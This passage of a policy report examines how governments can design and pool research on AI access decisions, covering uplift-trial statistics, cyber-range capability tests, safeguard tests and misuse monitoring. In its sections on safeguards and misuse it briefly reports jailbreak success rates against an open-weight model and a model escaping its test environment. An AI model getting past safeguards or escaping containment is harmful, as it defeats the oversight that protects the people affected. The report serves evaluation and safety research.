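Estimating uplift requires a different calculation, because researchers have to compare people with and without access to a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 novices, in which access to language models made success at a typical laboratory task an estimated 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have hindered the novices slightly or helped them a great deal. Finding out which would take more trials or a larger one.

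Ratios are easier to handle as logarithms. On that scale, the interval of 0.74 to 2.62 runs from −0.30 to 0.96, a width of 1.26. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary from one trial to the next, is about 0.32. The logarithm of 1.4 is 0.34, hardly more than one standard error. If the true effect is 1.4, another trial of this size would have only about an 18% chance of detecting it. Statisticians call this chance the trial's power and usually aim for at least 80%.

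To reach 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the effect has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero, so the standard error has to fall from 0.32 to 0.12. Combining k equal trials divides the standard error by the square root of k, so k has to be at least (0.32/0.12)², or a little over seven. That requires eight trials, with about 1,200 people in total.

This assumes that models help people equally everywhere, which is unlikely. Novices in Seoul may have better training in biology than novices in Nairobi, or use the models differently. If the true effects varied between sites with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the log scale, most sites would have effects between about 0.95 and 2.1. Each trial's variance would rise from 0.104 to 0.144, and the number of trials needed to ten.

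This variation between sites is a good reason to involve many countries. Adding participants at one site improves the estimate of the effect there, but not at the others. The table shows roughly how many participants a study would need to detect an average effect of 1.4 with 80% power, if each country runs one site and effects vary as above.

| Countries | Participants in each | Participants in total |
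|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,900 | 14,600 |
| 4 | 900 | 3,600 |
| 5 | 500 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 150 | 1,500 |

Two countries would not be enough, however many participants they enrolled. A large country could get some of the same benefit by running trials at several of its own sites, but only if those sites differ from each other as much as countries do.

Pooling also saves time. The trial took eight weeks, so one laboratory would need well over a year to run eight such trials in a row, while eight laboratories running one each could finish in two months. Speed matters because the models change quickly; OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial.

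These numbers are rough. The calculation assumes that the interval is symmetrical on the log scale, which is nearly true, and that the new trials are independent, equally large and similar in their tasks. It also assumes that the true effect is 1.4. If it is only 1.2, governments would need 25 trials even with no variation between sites. The figure of 0.2 for that variation is illustrative, since Hong and colleagues worked at a single site.

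Hong and colleagues calculated the estimate after the trial for a hypothetical task of the same general kind, so its interval also reflects variation between tasks. Recruiting more people for the same tasks would not remove that part of the uncertainty, so the new trials would have to include new tasks too. For the core tasks that the novices attempted, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Detecting an effect of that size would take about 10 trials, or 14 with the same variation between sites. Easier tasks or a longer trial could reduce the number of trials needed. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the comparison group to complete the core tasks, but fewer than 7% did, which made a difference harder to detect.

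### Frazier's case for international research

Frazier, a law professor, goes further and wants international research to come before regulation. He describes a cycle in which researchers study a technology's risks, governments write rules based on the findings, and the rules fund research into whatever remains unclear. He thinks research on AI's risks needs money, expertise and independence, and that national bodies lack all three. For example, a task force proposed an American research resource that would have received $2.6 billion up front and served about 19,000 users. But the resource's mission included maintaining American dominance in AI, so he doubts its researchers could have studied the risks freely.

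He also compares the American and European records in particle physics. In 1992 the US House of Representatives voted to stop funding a giant collider, while CERN, the European laboratory, was working on a similar one at roughly an eighth of the cost. This shows that pooling is worthwhile when research needs one enormous machine that can't be divided into smaller ones. Most research on downstream effects doesn't need such equipment. The biology trial needed one laboratory and some cheap laptops, and the American institute that runs the crash tests has a core team of fewer than ten engineers and scientists.

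His argument about expertise is better, since few countries have enough people who understand both AI and fields such as hospital security. His argument about independence is only partly convincing, because an international body would be less exposed to any one government but would still need funders. About 25 countries voluntarily fund the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments. When the Trump administration withdrew America's $2 million in 2017, the panel lost nearly half of its annual operating funds.

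Frazier himself doubts that governments would pool much. He thinks a "CERN for AI" is unlikely to work, because states see AI as a source of military and economic power and would hold resources back. He notes that even friendly states do this. American law, for example, prevents Japanese nationals from contributing to sensitive research sponsored by the United States. He therefore prefers a body like the IPCC. But the IPCC reviews existing studies, of which climate science has thousands. A panel on access decisions would have very few to review until somebody ran the trials and collected the incident records.

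Research also probably doesn't have to come before regulation, since regulation can supply the data for research. The European AI Office, for example, can demand information from developers because the EU passed a law. A government that waits for evidence before regulating might never get it.

### Shared errors, delay and leaks

Countries that use the same method make the same mistakes. For example, participants in an uplift trial know whether they have a model. Those without one may get discouraged and give up sooner, which would make the model look more useful than it is. Suppose this inflates the measured effect by a factor of 1.2 when the model makes no difference. A single trial of 153 people would wrongly report a significant effect about 9% of the time. Eight pooled trials would do so about 36% of the time, because pooling reduces random error but not bias, and everyone would trust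 the pooled result more.

A joint study should keep some variety in its methods so that a single design flaw doesn't affect every site. Most sites could follow the common design while two or three study the same question differently, such as by giving the comparison group a human tutor or a better search tool. If the results agree, a shared flaw is less likely to explain them. Splitting the sites this way makes the study less precise, but that loss is worth accepting for any finding that might decide whether a model is released.

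The objection that pooling research causes delay is partly right. The IPCC typically takes six to seven years between assessments, and reviewers sent more than 142,000 comments on the drafts of its fifth assessment. AI may be a harder subject. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes AI's impacts as more difficult to measure than climate change and more entangled in geopolitics. The June export controls lasted 18 days, so a consensus report on them would have arrived years after it was needed.

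But a joint trial doesn't need that kind of consensus. Governments only have to agree on the design and on who may see the data, and each can then publish its own conclusions. Agreeing on the design can also be slow, especially where governments disagree about which incidents count as serious, so they should do it before a model arrives. If they start negotiating when a 30-day preview opens, it will probably end before they agree.

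Leaks are more serious for some subjects than for others. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) examines how joint safety research could speed up a rival's progress, reveal sensitive information or create opportunities for harm. For example, tests of whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons may expose national security information to partners. Allies have less to fear from one another, but each extra partner is another place where material can leak. If each of ten institutes has an independent 2% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one is about 18%.

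Governments can reduce the damage from a leak by pooling only their less sensitive material. A count of how many novices finished a task is enough for the sample-size calculation, and it is much less useful to an attacker than a record of the prompts that helped them. This won't always work, because the finding that a particular model helps with a particular weapon is itself dangerous. A study that could produce such a finding should have few partners, even if that leaves it with too few participants for a precise result.

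### The case for separate national research

In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a Brookings commentary, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue for governing AI through a "network of networks" rather than one central body. Their model is the internet, which has no central government and keeps working when one part fails. Some efforts will overlap, but they see this as an advantage because governments can try different approaches and find out which work. They also expect a central body to get stuck in bureaucracy and geopolitical disputes.

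Events in 2026 support the view that separate research bodies are more resilient. CAISI stopped publishing its research, but AISI kept publishing. If the two had been a single body that depended on American approval, it might have stopped publishing altogether.

Separate teams are also better at finding problems that nobody has thought of. Suppose each team has a 30% chance of discovering a certain way to misuse a model, whatever its method. If five teams use the same method, they will mostly succeed or fail together, so the chance that at least one succeeds stays near 30%. If their methods are unrelated, that chance is about 83%. Real teams read the same papers, so their chance falls somewhere in between, but the advantage of using different methods is large.

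Academics are independent in a way that no group of governments is. A joint government study of the June directive would have included the government that issued it. OpenAI had the same conflict of interest when it monitored the effects of releasing GPT-2. Academics often depend on governments or companies for money and access, so they aren't fully independent either, but they have less reason to defend a particular decision.

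Kerry and colleagues are writing about governance in general, and their argument is much weaker for measuring small effects. If ten countries each ran a trial with 153 people and reported separately, and models made success 1.4 times as likely everywhere, about eight of the ten would find no significant effect. The other two would overestimate the effect, because a trial of this size reaches significance only if its estimate is at least about 1.9. Ministers would see eight reassuring reports and two alarming ones, all misleading, even though the ten trials together contain enough data to give roughly the right answer.

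Those countries could have avoided this without a joint institution. If they had agreed beforehand on the same tasks and the same measure of success, anyone could have combined their results afterwards. Each could still have paid for its own trial, hired its own staff and published when it liked.

### Which research is worth pooling

Brookings' 2021 report suggests that joint AI projects should, among other criteria, need resources on such a scale that pooling them adds significant value. The criterion was meant for projects that build AI for global problems, but it also works for research on access decisions, where two kinds of study meet it. The first is counts of rare, serious incidents, provided that every country uses the same definition and actively looks for them. The second is uplift trials where the likely effect is too small for one country to detect. In both cases governments need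 to combine the underlying data and not only share summaries, because each country can find nothing in its own data when the pooled data would show something.

For most tests of a model's abilities, exchanging results is enough. An institute can run the same test hundreds of times in a day, so it rarely lacks a large enough sample. Other institutes need its results and a good description of its method, and perhaps one of them should repeat the test as a check. Exchange also suits studies of economic benefits that depend heavily on local conditions. If French accountants become 20% faster with a model, that is useful background for South Korea, but averaging the two countries' results would produce a number that applies to neither. Where governments want to compare countries, they should agree on the measures and keep the results separate.

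The search for new kinds of misuse is better done separately, with teams choosing their own methods and sharing what they find with whoever can fix it. Research that depends on secret intelligence is also better done separately, as are urgent studies that a government needs before a preview ends. Governments should leave studies of their own access decisions partly to outsiders, and give them the data even when the results may be embarrassing.

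## Choosing questions that can change an access decision

Suppose an AI company has a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. It has given access to 50 vetted security firms and now proposes to offer the model to hospitals and utilities in six countries. This resembles Anthropic's expansion of Project Glasswing in June 2026. The six governments want to know whether wider access is safe. If they pool their research on that question, they will probably disagree about what the results mean, because "safe" could mean safe for the hospitals or safe for a bank in a seventh country that criminals attack with the model, using a hospital's stolen password.

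### A question that a study can answer

Researchers can study the narrower question of how choosing access option A over option B affects a specific outcome for a specific group over a set period.

In this case, option A is to give hospitals and utilities direct access through the company's servers, and option B is to leave the model with the 50 firms. Hospitals also benefit under option B, because some of those firms work for hospitals and hospital staff can use ordinary public models. Researchers who compared hospitals that have the model with hospitals that use no AI would therefore overstate the benefit of extending access.

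Official rules and guidance seldom call for this kind of comparison. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists only two instruments that mention uplift tests: the EU's code of practice and a 2024 document on AISI's approach to evaluations. The Network's guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), excludes such studies from its scope.

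The outcome to measure is harder to choose. Governments care most about successful attacks, but these are too rare for them to learn much from a six-month study of a few hundred hospitals. The number of flaws that hospitals fix is available sooner, but it's misleading. A hospital with the model will find more flaws, so it could fix twice as many as before and still have a longer list of unfixed ones. A fairer measure is the number of publicly known, serious flaws still open on a hospital's internet-facing systems. A national cyber agency can count these from outside by running the same scan on every hospital, whether or not it has the model. But the scan misses flaws that only the model can find, and the model may help most with those.

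The question then becomes, "Among public hospitals and utilities in the six countries, how does direct access to the model, rather than access for the 50 firms only, change the number of known serious flaws still open after six months?" The six-month period matters because staff may fall behind on repairs while they learn to use the model, and a six-week study might cover only that learning period.

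This question covers the benefits. The main risk is that people outside the approved organisations obtain the model, and the victims could be anywhere, so it needs a separate question: "Over the same six months, how many more confirmed cases of unauthorised use occur under option A than under option B?" A minister cannot tell from either answer whether wider access is safe, but can use both to decide whether the repairs are worth the unauthorised use.

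### Starting from the decision

France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) has published advice for evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access or expertise. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, evaluators should first establish what decision the work will inform, for whom, and what results would change the next step. They should then run light tests to see whether anything is worth studying in depth, and state the limitations when they report.

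At least three parties could decide who gets the model, which complicates the question of whom the research is for. The company might worry most about abuse of its accounts, its home government about foreign adversaries, and a health ministry about whether hospitals have the staff to use the model. Research may also be unable to change some of these decisions. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) noted that the US framework for new models was still unpublished and that it was unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, even an excellent study of option A could change nothing outside the United States.

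Before the study begins, the governments can write down which results would change their decision. To use illustrative numbers, they might agree to offer the model to every hospital if open flaws fall by at least a fifth and there are no more than two extra cases of unauthorised use. If flaws fall by less, the model stays with the security firms. If there are more than two extra cases, the company suspends the new accounts until it has found out why. Kembery and colleagues ask companies to publish similar criteria for extending access, withdrawing it and never granting it. If the governments would extend access whatever the result, they don't need to fund the study.

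Setting a threshold also changes the statistical test. Researchers usually test whether an effect differs from zero, but access might reduce open flaws by a real 5% and still not be worth the risk. *Informing specific decisions with rigorous evidence* (Fischer and Stein, 2021) describes a minister who will pay for school meals only if there is evidence that they work. Suppose the minister needs an effect above 0.2. IDinsight, the research organisation behind the work, explains that unless the study is huge, the measured effect must be much larger than 0.2 before researchers can statistically rule out a true effect of 0.2. With a standard error of 0.1, for example, it must reach about 0.4. A minister who insisted on this would reject many programmes whose true effects exceed the threshold.

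Fischer and Stein therefore recommend designing the study and its statistical test around the particular decision-maker. For the cyber model, the governments might accept fairly weak evidence that hospitals benefit but demand strong evidence that unauthorised use stays rare, because a few months' delay harms hospitals less than a leaked model harms its victims.

How much to spend on a study also depends on the decision. Devpolicy Blog's *Use it or produce it* (2026) describes a rule from Dean Karlan, a former chief economist of the US aid agency USAID. He thinks setting evaluation budgets as a share of a programme's cost is a mistake. He would have funders spend more when the evidence could influence a lot of future spending and when little is known, and less when the politics are already settled. By this rule, the six governments should spend more on the hospital study if they expect to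 face the same choice again for banks, schools and every later model.

INESIA's advice works less well for open-ended research. A team looking for unknown ways to misuse a model can't say in advance which decision its findings will change, and officials tend to think of decisions they already face. Sometimes politics also prevents officials from acting on a result. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, suggests that researchers can then support decision-makers in ways other than a rigorous evaluation. A sensible policy would require a named decision for large, expensive studies and set aside some money for exploratory work without one.

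### The record each country would keep

The six countries can only combine their results if they record the same things. Five items are probably the minimum.

| Item | What each country records | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | When each organisation was offered the model, first used it and lost it; the model version; a code for why access ended | Researchers count weeks without the model as weeks with it |
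| Users admitted | Type and size of organisation, number of accounts and access style; the same details for eligible organisations that did not get access | There is no comparison group |
| Safeguards | Which filters were on, who could switch them off, and the date of every change | A change in the filters looks like a change in the users |
| Incidents | What happened, when it happened and when someone noticed; severity on a shared scale; how staff looked for incidents | A country that looks harder seems more dangerous |
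| Outcomes | The agreed measure, such as open serious flaws, taken the same way with and without access, starting before anyone gets the model | Hospitals that were already good at repairs make the model look effective |

No single body has all of this information. The AI company knows who logged in and which filters were on, a hospital knows when its systems failed, and a national cyber agency may know who attacked it. All three therefore need to use the same code number for each organisation, or nobody can connect the hospital's incident to its access to the model.

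Data on organisations that didn't get the model is the easiest to neglect, because nobody has a contract with them and they gain nothing by filling in forms. Scanning them from outside spares them most of the work. Governments could also offer them earlier access in the next round in return for their data.

The code for why access ended can be simple. "Safety", "legal", "commercial" and "secret" would be enough to separate most withdrawals that might bias the results from those that only shorten the study. A government that won't share its reasons can choose "secret", and researchers can then check whether their conclusion still holds if they assume the worst about the affected weeks.

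The governments should start keeping this record even if they haven't settled on a question, because they can't measure later how many flaws were open before the model became available. The record doesn't commit them to a particular study. If they decide a year later that they care more about small hospitals than about utilities, they can use the same data.

### When waiting for a study pays

Hospitals go without the model while governments wait for a study's results, so even a good study can do more harm than good. An example with invented values shows how to weigh this. Suppose wider access has a 0.7 probability of turning out well, with a value of +40, and a 0.3 probability of turning out badly, with a value of −100. The expected value of opening access now is then 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 100 = −2. Keeping access closed has a value of 0, so it is slightly better.

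Suppose a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether access is good or bad. The chance that access is good and the result is favourable is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the chance that access is bad and the result is wrongly favourable is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Governments that open access only after a favourable result can expect 0.56 × 40 − 0.06 × 100 = 16.4, because they keep access closed and get 0 after an unfavourable one. The study therefore raises the expected value of the best choice from 0 to 16.4, and it is worth running if its cost and the losses from delay total less than 16.4.

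The figure depends heavily on what governments believe beforehand. The table changes only the chance that wider access turns out well.

| Chance that access turns out well | Value of opening now | Value of the best choice without a study | Value of the best choice with a study | What the study adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −58 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | −30 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 70% | −2 | 0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
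| 80% | 12 | 12 | 21.6 | 9.6 |
| 90% | 26 | 26 | 26.8 | 0.8 |
| 95% | 33 | 33 | 33 | 0 |

If governments think there is a 95% chance that access is good, they should open it even after an unfavourable result, because the study is more likely to be wrong than the access is to be bad. If they put the chance at 30%, they should keep access closed even after a favourable result. These cases illustrate INESIA's test, since no result would change the decision in either one. The study is most useful when governments are close to undecided.

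Delay reduces these values. Suppose the model is useful for 12 months before a better one replaces it, and that its benefits and harms are spread evenly over that time. A six-month study then leaves only half that time to use the answer, so it is worth 8.2 instead of 16.4. A rougher study that is right 70% of the time would be worth 10.6 with no delay, and 9.7 if it took one month. The quicker study is better even though it is wrong more often. On Think Tanks' *Three lessons on evaluation* argues from experience that limited evidence that arrives in time for a key decision is often better than robust evidence that doesn't.

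The value of a study also depends on whether governments can reverse the decision. If the company hosts the model and can close the new accounts, governments could open access now and run a three-month study on real users. Opening for those three months has an expected loss of only 0.5, a quarter of the −2, so it is worth doing if the study needs real users. But suppose the company posts the weights, and the whole −100 is unavoidable from that day if access is bad. A later study can't prevent any of that harm, so it is worth nothing to this decision. Governments have to do the research before such a release or decide without it.

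Governments that agree on the facts may still disagree about whether to wait for a study. A country that rates the harm at −40 instead of −100, perhaps because few of its hospitals are online, would value opening access now at +16 and gain only 4 more from the study. Another might rate the benefit much higher because it has no security firms of its own. A joint study should therefore report the size and likelihood of each effect so that each government can apply its own values.

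The real values are much less certain than these, access usually has more than two possible outcomes, and governments won't know in advance that a study is right 80% of the time. But trying a few plausible numbers takes an afternoon and can show that a proposed study has no realistic chance of changing the decision.

### Two American plans for acting on evidence

The United States once had a plan for making access decisions depend on evidence. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report President Biden had requested by executive order. NTIA concluded that there wasn't enough evidence either to restrict open-weight models or to rule out restricting them later. It recommended that the government collect evidence on their risks and benefits,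 evaluate it against indicators of risk, and act on the results, possibly by restricting some models.

NTIA focused on marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add beyond the risk from closed models and other existing technology. This gave it an alternative to compare open weights with. But it left the thresholds for action to later work, so nobody could say which finding would lead to a restriction.

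The plan soon lost its political support. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. His AI Action Plan that July favoured open-weight models and gave NTIA a role in promoting them to small businesses. There is no public sign that the government ran the three steps as a continuing programme. Other governments could still copy the design, preferably after setting the thresholds it left unspecified.

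In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* proposed two changes to Trump's June 2026 order. Under the order, the NSA's director both sets the classified standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. The first change would have the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI companies. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

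As a second change, the Federation wants NIST to consult the NSA and the US cyber defence agency CISA, then publish criteria for "trusted partners" based on what an organisation does.

The assessors could catch errors in the NSA's tests, but they would not be fully independent, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon. They would also be measuring what a model can do, which doesn't show what happens to a hospital that gets access to it. The published criteria would probably help researchers more. Researchers who know which hospitals qualify can name that group in their question and look for similar hospitals that narrowly miss the criteria as a comparison group.

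### Keeping up with new models

Anthropic had two newer versions of Mythos within about five months of announcing the first. If the six governments had started a six-month study on the day of that announcement, the model they studied would have been two versions behind by the time they finished. They can't make hospitals fix flaws faster, but they can do the quicker research first.

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) suggests starting with cheap tests and moving to more expensive ones only if the results are unclear or worrying. It illustrates this with three tests of hacking ability. HonestCyberEval shows the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw, which makes the task easy and the test cheap. BountyBench is closer to security experts' working conditions, but evaluators have to set up several systems.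 CyberGym covers many more flaws and appears to be the most expensive. A model that fails HonestCyberEval even after being shown where to look is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but passing is only weak evidence of danger.

A model like Mythos would presumably pass the easy test at once. The screening is more useful for narrower questions, such as whether the hospital version will write attack code despite its extra safeguards.

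Tests that use little computing power can also give false reassurance. UK AISI has found that tests with a fixed computing budget can systematically underestimate what the best models, especially newer ones, can do when they work on their own. Some tests now need hundreds of millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so a model may fail only because the evaluators stopped it too early. Evaluators can guard against this by giving the model a much larger budget on a few tasks and checking whether its score keeps rising. UK AISI also advises evaluators to check their results even when resources are limited, for example by reading transcripts, which can show whether a broken tool caused a failure.

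Quick tests still cost money. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one research group spent about $40,000 to test nine models on nine benchmarks. A national institute can afford that, and it is small compared with the cost of following hundreds of hospitals for months.

After the quick tests, the governments can widen access in stages and set a date to review each one. The company might admit 10 hospitals in each country for six weeks, then 50 for three months, then everyone who qualifies. The first stage is long enough to show whether staff share passwords and whether the filters block ordinary repairs. It's too short to reveal an attack that takes months to prepare, so the governments should keep monitoring the first hospitals after the others join. Hospitals still waiting for access can serve as a comparison group.

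The governments also need to agree on what happens if the evidence isn't ready by a review date. If access lapses automatically when the research is late, hospitals lose a tool they have started to rely on. If access widens automatically, the company has little reason to hand over its data on time. A reasonable default is to keep the current users and admit no more until the results arrive.

Some results will still be useful when the next model appears because they depend mostly on the hospital. These include how long it takes to install a repair, how often its staff share passwords and how many incidents its monitoring misses. Researchers will have to measure again which flaws the model finds. UK AISI described an early version of this approach, in which it tested models after release partly to create a baseline for new ones. If the new model performs about as well as the old one on the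 same tests and has the same safeguards, governments can provisionally apply the hospital results to it. If it does much better, they should repeat at least the first stage.

Reassuring results about misuse go out of date faster than worrying ones. If one model gave criminals a lot of help, a stronger model with the same safeguards probably will too, but if the first gave them little help, the second may still give them a lot. Whether a finding of little benefit holds for a better model depends largely on what limited the benefit. If hospitals gained little from the first model because it missed too many flaws, a better model could change the result. If they already knew of more flaws than their staff could fix, a model that finds even more will mostly add to the backlog, and the governments might do better to pay for more technicians.

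## Measuring effects on misuse and security

The six governments deciding on wider access to a cyber model planned to count cases of unauthorised use. That count leaves out much of what they need to know, because someone who obtains the model does harm only if the safeguards fail, the model is useful for an attack, the person carries out the attack and the victim's defences don't stop it.

Capability tests measure what a model can do by itself in a simulation, and tests with and without safeguards show how much of that ability a user can access. Randomised trials measure how much a model helps people. After release, researchers can monitor for actual misuse. Monitoring comes closest to measuring real harm, but researchers have the least control over what they are comparing.

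### What a model can do in a simulation

UK AISI tests models on narrow tasks, each covering one hacking skill, and on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to take over step by step. Its range "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and a 32-step route through them. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results for two leading models of April 2026. A later version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the cyber range The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, since two equally good models would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. The Mythos Preview version was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

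The narrow tasks had become too easy. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens because the best models otherwise succeed too often for AISI to estimate how long a task they can handle. The research organisation Epoch AI thinks near-perfect scores on several benchmarks hid how much better Mythos Preview was than GPT-5.5 at writing code that exploits flaws. Some early comparisons had also used an older version of Mythos Preview.

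AISI therefore built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over this network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never took it over.

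The network had automated protection but no security team to respond, and a setup error let the models start further inside it than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He added that many real networks may be less secure than this one.

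Capability tests help a government decide whether a model needs any restriction, and they roughly indicate what attackers could do if the weights leaked. They are much less useful for choosing between chat access and fine-tuning access, because no human attacker takes part in the tests. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a person. A skilled attacker might help a stuck model continue, while a novice might misdirect it.

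### How much of that ability safeguards block

AISI switched off the safeguards of both Astra models before testing them, so the results don't describe the versions available to the public. The same issue affects comparisons between models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with American closed models, which users can reach only through their developers' services. The institutes disabled the closed models' safeguards, but Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

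On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. But an attacker using the public versions might get more help from Kimi K3 if the stronger models refuse. To learn how access affects misuse, researchers have to test the versions that people can get.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the safeguards on Claude models with those on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai. In simulations, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked on Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Zhipu, so an outside institute should repeat the test. Even a good score would mean less for GLM-5.3 than for Claude, because users can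 retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards.

The most useful test for an access decision keeps the model the same and changes only the safeguards. Suppose a model completes 5% of hacking tasks with its safeguards on, 20% when evaluators try to get around them, and 60% with the safeguards off. A vetted firm with the version without safeguards then has an advantage of 55 percentage points over a casual user and 40 over a user who tries to get around the safeguards. The second comparison matters more to a government worried about criminals.

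Even this test can miss part of the protection that a hosted service provides. If a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. If the developer bans the account after ten blocked requests, that chance falls to roughly 10% for the account. The attacker can open more accounts, so the benefit depends on how well the developer checks new customers.

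Safeguard tests can inform the choice between public and vetted access to a model. They can't show how many people would try to misuse the model under either option, or whether those people would know how to use its answers.

### Whether a model helps people

Hong and colleagues addressed part of that gap with their biology trial in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned the 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. In one, 77 people could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone worked without guidance in a real laboratory, on tasks that together model a procedure for making a virus. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a chatbot may also be more motivated or skilled.

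Four of the people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of those without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but the 95% interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about three quarters.

The models seem to have helped more with partial progress. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the group with models completed 21 of them. That group also finished one routine task about six days sooner. But participants who used the models more did no better on that task. Of those with models, 40% never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

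These results contrast with those from tests of knowledge. In December 2025, UK AISI reported that models outperformed PhD-level experts on laboratory troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. A government that relied only on the knowledge tests would probably have expected a larger effect in the laboratory.

The trial does not establish how much risk current models pose. Its participants used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. People have also had more practice with AI, and some newer tools specialise in biology. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. The trial also included no experienced biologists, who might get much more out of the same model.

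Some features of the trial would have made the models look more helpful than they are in practice. The versions in the trial had no safety classifiers, so members of the public might have received less help than the participants did. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a criminal would have to obtain. It isn't clear whether these features affected the results more than the age of the models did, and the only way to find out is to run new trials.

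The trial's main limitation for an access decision is its comparison group. One group had access to several models without classifiers, and the other had no access to models. The trial didn't compare chat access with fine-tuning access, or a filtered model with an unfiltered one. In a new trial, the comparison group should be able to use existing models, as in the hospital study.

### Looking for misuse after release

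A trial pays people to attempt a task, so it can't show how many would attempt it for their own reasons. Governments need records of real misuse to learn that. Developers can search their logs, police can examine criminals' computers, and security firms can report which tools attackers use.

The public evidence is patchy. Booz Allen, a consultancy with a commercial interest in the threat, lists several serious cases in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). They include a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 and described as almost entirely AI-run, suspected Chinese attacks on government bodies in another Asian country in August 2026, and the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, in which a model escaped its test environment. The break-in was a serious failure, but no customer was misusing the model, so it provides little evidence about who should have access.

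Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, a newsletter article for defenders, reports plenty of AI use in phishing emails and fake websites, but little evidence that attackers routinely use AI to create attacks on previously unknown flaws. He guesses that they don't need to, because attacks on years-old flaws still work. This is compatible with Booz Allen's list, since a few serious cases show that misuse is possible but not how common it is.

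Counts of reports are also hard to interpret. The NCSC's sharp rise in reports of AI-assisted attacks in November might mean that attacks increased or that victims had become more likely to suspect AI. Investigators may not be able to tell which model an attacker used, and an attacker can use several.

Monitoring is especially misleading when governments compare hosted models with open-weight ones. Suppose criminals misuse a hosted model 20 times and an open-weight model 100 times. If the hosted model's developer detects half of its cases and investigators detect 5% of the open-weight cases, the records will show ten cases for the hosted model and five for the open-weight one. A government that used the raw counts would conclude that the open-weight model was half as dangerous, even though criminals had misused it five times as often.

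Governments can partly correct for this by counting damage to victims regardless of which model the attacker used, and by comparing types of attack. A model that is good at finding software flaws should affect break-ins through new flaws more than break-ins with stolen passwords. If both rise by the same amount after a release, something else is probably responsible. The comparison is imperfect because attackers might also use the model to steal passwords.

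Of the four methods, only monitoring can show that people are misusing a model under the current access decision. It can't show how much misuse there would have been under another decision unless some comparable group had different access.

### How many months a restriction may buy

The head start that a restriction gives defenders lasts only until attackers get a similar model. Researchers can estimate its length by measuring how far open-weight models trail closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

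AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On the ranges, it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks.

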